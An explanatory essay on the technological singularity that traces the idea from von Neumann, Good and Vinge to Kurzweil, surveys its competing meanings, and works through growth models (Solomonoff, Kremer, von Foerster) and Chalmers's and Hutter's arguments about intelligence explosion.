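# The technological singularity as a concept: machine intelligence that improves itself, copies itself, pools its minds and runs at extreme speed

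## What the singularity hypothesis claims and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technology, especially machine intelligence, advances so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition or prediction. The singularity hypothesis is the family of claims that such a point will come. In the most popular version, the cause is a feedback loop in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs an even better one, and each round takes less time than the last. Mathematicians have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Science-fiction writers took it up in the 1980s, and in 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun.

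The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0. Physicists also use the word for the centre of a black hole. A few people who speak of a technological singularity mean literal growth to infinity, but most use the word as a metaphor.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

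The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. The recollection is one sentence in a long article, mostly about mathematics, and it directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science. Ulam did not record which of them chose the word, and he did not mention intelligent machines there.

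The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, brought machine intelligence into the idea. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good gave no rate for the explosion, and whether one follows from his premises is disputed.

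Two of Good's side remarks matter almost as much as his main argument. The first answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. Many later writers have shared his assumption that the step from human level to far beyond it is short. The second remark concerned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. So in 1965 he had already described both forms of the loop, the machine that builds a successor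 and the machine that upgrades itself. He also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be an artificial neural network that learned by reinforcement, which fairly describes the systems now in use.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its name. He recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. In January 1983 he published a short column in *Omni* magazine, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column, he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly describing a problem for science fiction writers. He wrote that a novelist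 who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later he turned the column into an argument, for a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single intelligent entity;
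- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge reasoned that progress would speed up once an intelligence greater than ours drove it, and that part of this progress would be the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought Good had understood the runaway but not what it meant for people. The machine, Vinge argued, would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also distinguished two kinds of superhumanity that later writers often conflate. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. He doubted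 that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not add up to one human insight.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and stood by his forecasts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. He added the idea that humans would merge with the machines through brain implants and nanotechnology, as the journalist Jeremy Kahn notes in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026). Kurzweil's argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, whose steps the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg summarised in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the methods for the next, so progress is exponential. As a method becomes cheaper and more effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of growth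 itself rises. When one approach is exhausted, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must be, another takes its place. Kurzweil applies this law to both biological evolution and technology, so his singularity continues a long-running trend, whereas Good's explosion starts with one particular machine.

### Nine meanings of one word

By 2010 the term had acquired what Sandberg called "an unfortunately large number of meanings". He counted nine.

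| Meaning | What it claims | A proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop the next technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
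| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces an intelligence greater than the human kind | The Singularity Institute, a research organisation |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what happens after a certain point | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin, cyberneticist |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and less stability, and ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette, physicist |
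| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts to slow | Theodore Modis, physicist and forecaster |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some domain reaches an infinite rate in finite time | Almost nobody; Frank Tipler, a physicist, is a possible exception |

Three groups of definitions dominate the literature: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. They are less compatible than their shared name suggests. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007, Kurzweil extends his growth curves past the arrival of superhuman machines, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that nobody can see past that point. The inflexion point fits even less well, because it makes the singularity the date when acceleration ends. Two people can therefore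 agree on the decade in which "the singularity" will come but disagree about whether progress will speed up or slow down afterwards.

Sandberg thought each meaning was itself ambiguous. The change might happen to one machine or a small group, or to the whole economy, and it might happen on the timescale of computers or of history. He also complained that critics had dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they took the word to imply a mathematical infinity, the one meaning that hardly anyone defends. *From AGI to ASI*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tim Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), notes that only growth whose percentage rate keeps rising with size has a true singularity in its equation, but people now apply the word to any rapid take-off in machine intelligence.

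### Models, weights, instances and compute

The older authors wrote about "machines". The present debate is about AI models, and a handful of terms make it much easier to follow.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer sets the weights automatically by running the model on a vast number of examples and tasks. After each batch, it adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have given better results. The trained weights are stored as a file. An operator runs the model by loading this file onto chips, and each running copy is called an instance. One set of weights can supply as many instances as there are chips to run them, and every instance starts with all the ability that training produced.

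People do not work like the machines the singularity hypothesis describes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, opened a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 by listing his credentials: he was a human being, there was one of him, and it had taken him almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*).

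Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run AI systems. It depends on how good the chips are and how many there are. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given level of capability requires. If it triples every year, a job that needs 900 chips today needs 300 next year and 100 the year after. A better algorithm therefore has the same effect as adding more chips.

Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate the growth of "effective compute" from three factors. Compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and investment in hardware by about 2.5 a year for the last decade. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year on their cautious figure, though one recent estimate is closer to sixfold. Multiplying the three cautious factors gives a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase. Ten more years at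 that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough in principle to replace each instance running today with more instances than there are people on Earth.

Spending is the weak point in that calculation, because ten years of growth at 2.5 times a year would multiply it by about 9,500, which no economy could afford. Their calculation without any growth in spending is more useful. Better chips and algorithms alone would still cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, so something that costs $1 billion today would cost under $1,000 in ten years. This also assumes that the trends hold, but it doesn't require spending to grow.

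### How the parts are meant to feed one another

The popular version of the hypothesis combines four ideas. The first, which comes from Good, is that machine intelligence could repeatedly improve itself. The second is copying. Sandberg thought extremely rapid growth was likely if minds, whether AI or simulated brains, could be duplicated like software. The third is pooling, which covers any arrangement in which many instances work as a group. Vinge's awakened networks are an extreme case. The fourth is that machine minds could run at extreme speed.

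Suppose a company has a model that does AI research about as well as a good human researcher, and enough chips to run 10,000 instances of it. The company loads the same weights 10,000 times, with no one to recruit or teach. The instances pool their work by dividing up a long list of possible experiments and sharing each finding within seconds. If each instance reads, writes code and reasons at ten times the human pace, the group does in about five weeks what 10,000 people would do in a year. One of the findings is a new model design that reaches the same ability with half the compute. The same chips can now run 20,000 instances, or 10,000 instances of a larger and more capable model. With more or better researchers, the second round should finish sooner than the first, and the third sooner than the second.

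Nobody disputes that an AI could be copied, since copying is an ordinary file operation, but the rest is less certain. Twenty thousand instances may not make discoveries twice as fast as ten thousand if they are all waiting for the same experiments to finish on the same chips, and the next way to halve the compute needed may be much harder to find than the last. Genewein and colleagues accept that a loop of this kind could in principle produce faster-than-exponential growth. They add that in finite natural systems friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve well before anything dramatic happens, and that nobody yet knows at what point growth would slow in AI research.

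### Why the question is live in late 2026

For most of its history, the hypothesis concerned machines that did not exist. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so people can measure at least one part of the self-improvement loop. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that people are still far better than Claude at choosing which goals to pursue. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that by September Claude was leading 26% of the company's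 model research and development, under human supervision. Laboratories disagree on whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement. Some use the term for any contribution by AI to better models, which has been going on for years. Others reserve it for a system that designs and builds its successor entirely on its own, and Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet" by that standard.

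The announcements that the singularity has arrived have the same problem. Elon Musk made one in January 2026, and Sam Altman followed in July with "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained that he meant a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Clark told his audience in October that the singularity had begun that year, but he defined it as AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep pace, and his evidence included AI solutions to long-open problems in mathematics. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated it to 1 January in a letter to their investors, though they conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe's evidence, Kahn reports, was that the number of firms incorporating through one of its products had more than doubled. That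 may well be a sign of accelerating change, the first meaning in Sandberg's list, but it is not evidence that a machine can design a better machine.

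## Growth to infinity in finite time

A quantity has a finite-time blow-up if, by its equation, it reaches infinity at a definite date. This is the literal meaning behind the metaphor of a singularity. Suppose that something doubles in two years, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years. After ten doublings the quantity is 1,024 times its starting size, and the infinitely many doublings still to come all fit into the remaining day and a half or so.

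### Two arguments for shrinking doubling times

In a 1996 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this series into an argument about AI. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes the central passage. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years with people doing the research. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AIs running on those computers did the research instead. Two years after the AIs reached human level, their speed would double. They would then do two years' work in one year, so the next doubling would take a year, the one after that six months, and so on.

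The weak step is the assumption that research speeds up exactly as much as the chips do. Yudkowsky returned to it later in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998. He admitted that he could not say how much this would slow them down, but he thought it "way off base" to expect chip progress to fall back to its 1998 level. If doubling the speed of computers less than doubles the speed of research, each doubling takes more than half as long as the last.

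Hutter, a computer scientist, considers the doubling argument the most compelling one for a singularity. He calls it Solomonoff's law, after Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning who published a version of it eleven years before Yudkowsky. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. In his version, progress accelerates because the number of researchers grows, rather than because they get faster, as in Yudkowsky's.

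Solomonoff also wrote his argument as a pair of equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the amount spent on AI each year, and A is 0.1733, the value that makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. The first equation means that money adds machine researchers, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Dividing the second by the first gives x in terms of c, and putting the result back into the first leaves one equation:

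dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For any positive R, c reaches infinity in finite time. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity in 4.62 years. He gave 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so spending a hundred times less makes the time less than five times as long. Solving the equation exactly shortens each of the three times by about a tenth of a year.

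He then attached dates to the model. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. After 40 more years of halving, they would cost $100 million. The model's growth would therefore start in about 2025, and with spending of $10 million a year, the blow-up would come about 11 years later. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that this one depended on computing costs continuing to fall through technologies nobody had yet discovered. He still thought the community would "very likely" grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But by his own equation, c is only about 10 a little over a year before the blow-up and passes 100 six weeks before it, so most of the growth he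 was confident about comes at the end, where he had least reason to trust the equation.

### The general equation

Sandberg reviews dozens of growth models, and much of the mathematics comes down to a single equation:

dx/dt = g·x^φ

The left side is the speed at which x grows. What x should measure for intelligence is a separate problem. The constant g sets the overall pace, and the exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how strongly the size of x affects its growth. The percentage growth rate is g·x^(φ−1), so as x grows, the rate falls if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and rises if φ is above 1.

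To solve the equation, move every x to one side, which gives x^(−φ) dx = g dt, and integrate. If x₀ is the starting value and φ is not 1, the result is:

x^(1−φ) = x₀^(1−φ) − (φ − 1)·g·t

When φ is below 1, the right side grows steadily and x rises as a power of time. It has no upper limit but takes longer and longer to double. When φ equals 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential, x₀·e^(gt). When φ is above 1, the left side is a negative power of x, which shrinks towards zero as x grows. The right side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a definite time:

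T = x₀^(1−φ) / (g(φ − 1))

In hyperbolic growth, x becomes infinite at a finite time T. Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff with first discussing such growth in connection with self-improving AI.

The table covers four values of φ with x₀ = 1 and g = 0.1 a year, so x initially grows at 10% a year in every row.

| φ | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | x after 10 years | x after 50 years | x after 100 years |
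|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| 1 | the same time | 2.7 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | half as long | infinite | – | – |

Yudkowsky's series belongs in the last row, and so does Solomonoff's model once c is large. The doubling time doesn't have to halve at each step for the total time to be finite. If each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, the total is still finite, though here it is 100 years instead of 10. So the problem raised in the objection about the Intel engineers could delay the blow-up for a long time without preventing it.

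The table also shows how hard it is to tell from early data which kind of growth is under way. After ten years, x is 2.7 if φ is 1 and 2.9 if φ is 1.1. A small measurement error would hide that difference, even though x becomes infinite at year 100 if φ is 1.1 and only grows exponentially if φ is 1.

Kurzweil doubted that φ could be above 1. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg summarises, he said he could find no theoretical reason for knowledge to grow in proportion to a power of itself greater than 1. He preferred to multiply x by its logarithm, because doubling the number of people on the internet does not double its value to each user. An equation of that kind, dx/dt = (1 + ln x)·x, gives a double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially but x is finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm, however, makes x reach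 infinity in finite time again. Sandberg also found a weakness in Kurzweil's own model, which assumes that computing resources grow exponentially whatever happens to knowledge. He argued that if knowledge helped to increase those resources at all, the model would behave like the equation with φ above 1.

### People and technology

An economic model shows how an exponent of 2 can arise from ordinary assumptions. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, set out to explain why the human population had grown faster and faster for most of its history. He assumed that the output of an economy depends on its technology A, its population p and a fixed amount of land:

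Y = A·p^α, with α below 1

Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the land. Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population rises when income is above subsistence level and falls when it is below, which keeps income at that level. Technology therefore limits population, and p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If land's share of output, 1 − α, is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

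His other assumption concerned inventors. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and an invention costs no more to make if a billion people use it than if a thousand do. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to population:

(dA/dt)/A = b·p

where b is research productivity per person. Since the percentage growth of population is 1/(1−α) times that of technology, the two assumptions combine into:

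dp/dt = [b/(1−α)]·p²

This is the general equation with φ = 2. More people make more inventions, which feed more people.

Kremer's data fit the prediction well. The world's population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 2.5 billion in 1950, an increase of about 630 times. Its annual growth rate rose about 400 times, from 0.0045% to 1.8%. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with roughly half a percentage point of extra annual growth. The early figures are rough estimates, but dropping everything before 200 BC hardly changed the result. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that technology had advanced faster in those that started with more people.

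He then let the effect of existing technology on new inventions vary. From modern growth rates and the historical record, he estimated that 1% more technology raises the flow of new technology by only about 0.4%, while 1% more people raises it by about 1.2%. Because the exponent of 0.4 is well below 1, a fixed number of people would make slower than exponential progress. Growth in his model reached infinity in finite time because technology also increased the number of inventors. In Solomonoff's model, machines take the place of those additional people. Sandberg describes another version in which the population never grows and the feedback comes through investment in research equipment. Technology and capital can then reach infinity together in finite time, even if neither could alone. Whether AI research has feedback this strong is an empirical question.

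### Friday 13 November 2026

More than thirty years before Kremer, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois had fitted a similar equation to the world's population and calculated when it would become infinite. The journal *Science* published their paper in November 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual view that crowding slows a population down, because animals compete for food and space. People can communicate, they argued, and so can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

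N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, and the fit corresponds to a φ of about 2.01. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for a formula that covers two thousand years. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The paper predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because technology had always kept up with population.

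The year 2026.87 falls on Friday 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The population scientist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the choice of day was a joke (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*), and the paper gives the date a margin of plus or minus five and a half years. Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect the population to become infinite. Their subtitle made this conditional on population growing as it had "in the last two millenia", and they ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting families to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its real subject was this control of growth.

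The date has passed. The world's population is about 8.3 billion and growing by 0.83% a year, according to the United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The next table compares the formula with population figures from Kremer (up to 1990), Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) (for 1999), and Statistics Times (for 2026).

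| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| October 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| July 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

Sandberg dates the formula's failure to 1970, while Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that the formula worked until the 1990s. The dates differ because the growth rate fell short of the formula about two decades before the total population did. The growth rate peaked around 1970, at 2.1% a year by Johansen and Sornette's figures, and within a few years it was below the rate that the formula required. But the population was above the formula's curve at that point, and the curve did not overtake it until the 1990s.

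Kremer's model accounts for the change. He at first assumed that population adjusts instantly to better technology, but people can only have children so fast. By the end of 2025, Shendruk notes, the formula had the population doubling every six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, richer people have more surviving children. At higher incomes they have fewer, partly because education costs more and parents' time is worth more. Growth therefore slows because of prosperity rather than hunger or lack of room. At Kremer's rate of half a percentage point per billion people, the population would now be growing by more than 4% a year, about five times the actual rate. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then shrink slightly. Technology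 continued to improve but no longer produced ever more people, so the feedback loop between the two ended.

### What an impossible infinity is worth

No population, economy or computer can be infinite, but Sandberg would still judge a growth model that has a blow-up by how well it fits the finite part of the curve. He cites economists who reject such models on principle. They rule out φ above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and φ below 1 because, run backwards, the model has knowledge starting from nothing at a definite date. This leaves only exponential growth, where φ equals 1. Sandberg thinks the standard is unreasonable, since nobody needs a simplified model to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists treat them as marking where the theories stop applying.

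The physicists Johansen and Sornette regard a blow-up as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, as when a substance changes phase. Their example is a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the ideal equations, the coin completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time. A real coin spins faster and faster until friction suddenly stops it, close to the moment when the equations reach infinity. Johansen and Sornette fitted world population and several economic series up to about 2000 and put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth had peaked around 1970, about 80 years before that date. Because 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand they had studied, they took the peak as evidence that the transition had already begun.

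The mathematics supports part of this. One of the replies to Vinge in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* points out that "a simple resistive term" removes any singularity, and that real systems always have one. Take the case of φ = 2 from the first table and subtract a small resistance:

dx/dt = 0.1·x² − 0.0001·x³

Now x can never pass 1,000, because at that size the two terms cancel. But it still passes 500 just after year 10, almost exactly when the original equation reaches infinity. The original equation therefore gives a good estimate of when x changes dramatically, even though x never becomes infinite.

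It gave no indication of how large the change would be. If the resistance is 20 times as strong, x levels off at 50 instead of 1,000, but growth at the start is only 2% slower, a difference well within the 7% error of the 1960 fit. So if the blow-up only marks where the equation fails, the equation cannot predict how far growth will go. Hutter openly accepts this. He thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a strict singularity, but that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that growth up to those limits would reasonably approximate one. His case then depends on where the limits lie and whether anything stops growth sooner, neither of which is in the equation.

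Early resistance to growth also makes the predicted date unreliable. World population left its hyperbolic path about half a century before the predicted blow-up, and the date that Johansen and Sornette calculated from four more decades of data lies outside the first prediction's margin of error. It is also unclear whether the change will be a leap forward or a slowdown. Johansen and Sornette hoped for a "qualitatively new level" of human development, but population growth has so far slowed. If either counts as the predicted change of regime, a blow-up in an equation is evidence only that the present trend will end. Predicting a leap in machine intelligence requires a separate argument about what drives the growth and what would hold it back.

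## Intelligence as the quantity that grows

An equation for runaway growth has to specify what is growing. In the population models of Kremer and von Foerster, that quantity, x, is the number of people, and it is obvious what doubling it means. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that anyone proposing a singularity must first name the quantity, then argue that it will grow ever faster and that its growth will cause a break in human history. The usual choice is intelligence, which has no agreed unit.

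### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

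1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning no disasters, resource shortages, or decisions not to build the next machine.

Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it too. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. If they use what he called an extendible method, one that is easy to improve, a better AI soon follows. Machine learning, which produces today's models, is extendible. Biological reproduction makes human-level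 intelligence but is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain ever more exactly.

The third premise contains the explosion. Suppose a designer builds a system that is more intelligent than the designer by some amount δ. If that system can build another that is better by at least δ, and so on, the chain eventually reaches superintelligence. The chain keeps going on the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. A designer that is 10% more intelligent can then design systems that are 10% more intelligent.

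Much depends on that thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, even infinitely many generations produce a total gain of only about 21%. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out shrinking gains, because each gain has to be at least δ. That answers the logical objection but leaves open whether machines could keep making gains of that size. He agreed that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on this question, and was disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had focused on it.

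Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is that small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is evidence for a single step, but the thesis is about a long chain of them. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of the argument. In it, a "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits the gains. Chalmers thought that designing AI might differ from teaching in both respects, but the form of the argument alone doesn't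 show that it does.

### Doing without a definition

Many researchers deny that there is any single property called intelligence, so Chalmers restated the argument without it. His version applies to any ability G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of G can build systems with proportionately more of G. If people can already build a system with more G than they have, G will grow from one generation to the next. If a high enough level of G also guarantees any given level of H, another ability that people care about, then H will explode along with G. In his example, G is programming ability and H is a particular kind of reasoning.

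The link between G and H is an empirical matter. Chalmers found it more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. He also noted that the link can be indirect, since a brilliant programmer no happier than anyone else might still build happy systems.

Hutter mostly agreed with this analysis, but complained that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents a proper discussion or definition of intelligence". The restated argument gives no idea what ultra-intelligent beings would do, or what it would mean for their intelligence to explode. Hutter was especially concerned about whether a program is more intelligent than another if it always gives the same answers but runs faster. If it isn't, a civilisation of machines could speed up without limit and never become more intelligent. Chalmers had treated speed and intelligence as separate from the start. In his reply, though, he imagined a being that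 does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and he counted it as many levels beyond us. Chalmers proposed distinguishing speed improvements from better algorithms, then simply stipulating which of them count as intelligence.

Chalmers's restatement avoids defining intelligence, but it still needs a numerical scale for G, because "proportionately more of G" makes sense only if ratios between amounts of G are meaningful.

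### A score for every possible agent

Hutter already had a definition to offer. With Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, he had collected some 70 definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research and boiled them down to one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula, now known as the Legg-Hutter score:

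Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score, and π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, meaning any game or task that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if it is right. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments where this total never exceeds 1. The sum runs over all such environments, of which there are infinitely many.

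K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so a 3-bit environment counts for 1/8 and a 10-bit one for 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard preferring simple explanations as part of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A longer formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 counts as wrong on intelligence tests. The weighting penalises specialists. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one environment with a tiny weight. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher.

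The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, with the formula's weight, 2^(−K), as its probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities, works out the expected reward of every available course of action across the remaining hypotheses, and takes the first action of the best course. Another agent may earn more reward than AIXI in a particular environment, but none can have a higher weighted average across all of them.

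Nobody can build AIXI, since no program can work out K for every environment. Nobody can calculate the score for the same reason, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the score is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Programs can approach AIXI from below, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for equal gains in score.

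Even if the maximum score is hard to reach, it limits how much the score can grow. No environment gives a total reward above 1, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 or grow exponentially for long. If the human score is above 1% of AIXI's, a hundredfold increase over the human level is impossible. Hutter accepted that, at face value, a maximum rules out an intelligence explosion. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, for example, an agent could learn to play perfectly, after which no agent could play better, however fast its computer.

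He didn't think this settled the matter for the real world, because nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that the human brain, which is specialised for information from human senses, might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. If so, machines would have plenty of room to surpass humans. Hutter added that, just as split seconds decide races, a minute difference in score near the top might decide who survives.

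### What a change of scale does

Hutter also showed that rescaling a bounded measure of intelligence can make it go to infinity. For example, a chess program's skill I might rise steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, over a year. Measuring skill as 1/(1 − I) instead keeps the ranking of any two programs the same, but the new number goes to infinity at the end of the year. Hutter called this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real explosion of intelligence, because the program only approaches perfect chess.

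The same thing can happen to any measure of ability. Suppose an AI's score, x, doubles with each generation. One person might instead measure the same machines by the logarithm of x, and another by 1 − 1/x.

| Generation | x | log₂ x | 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

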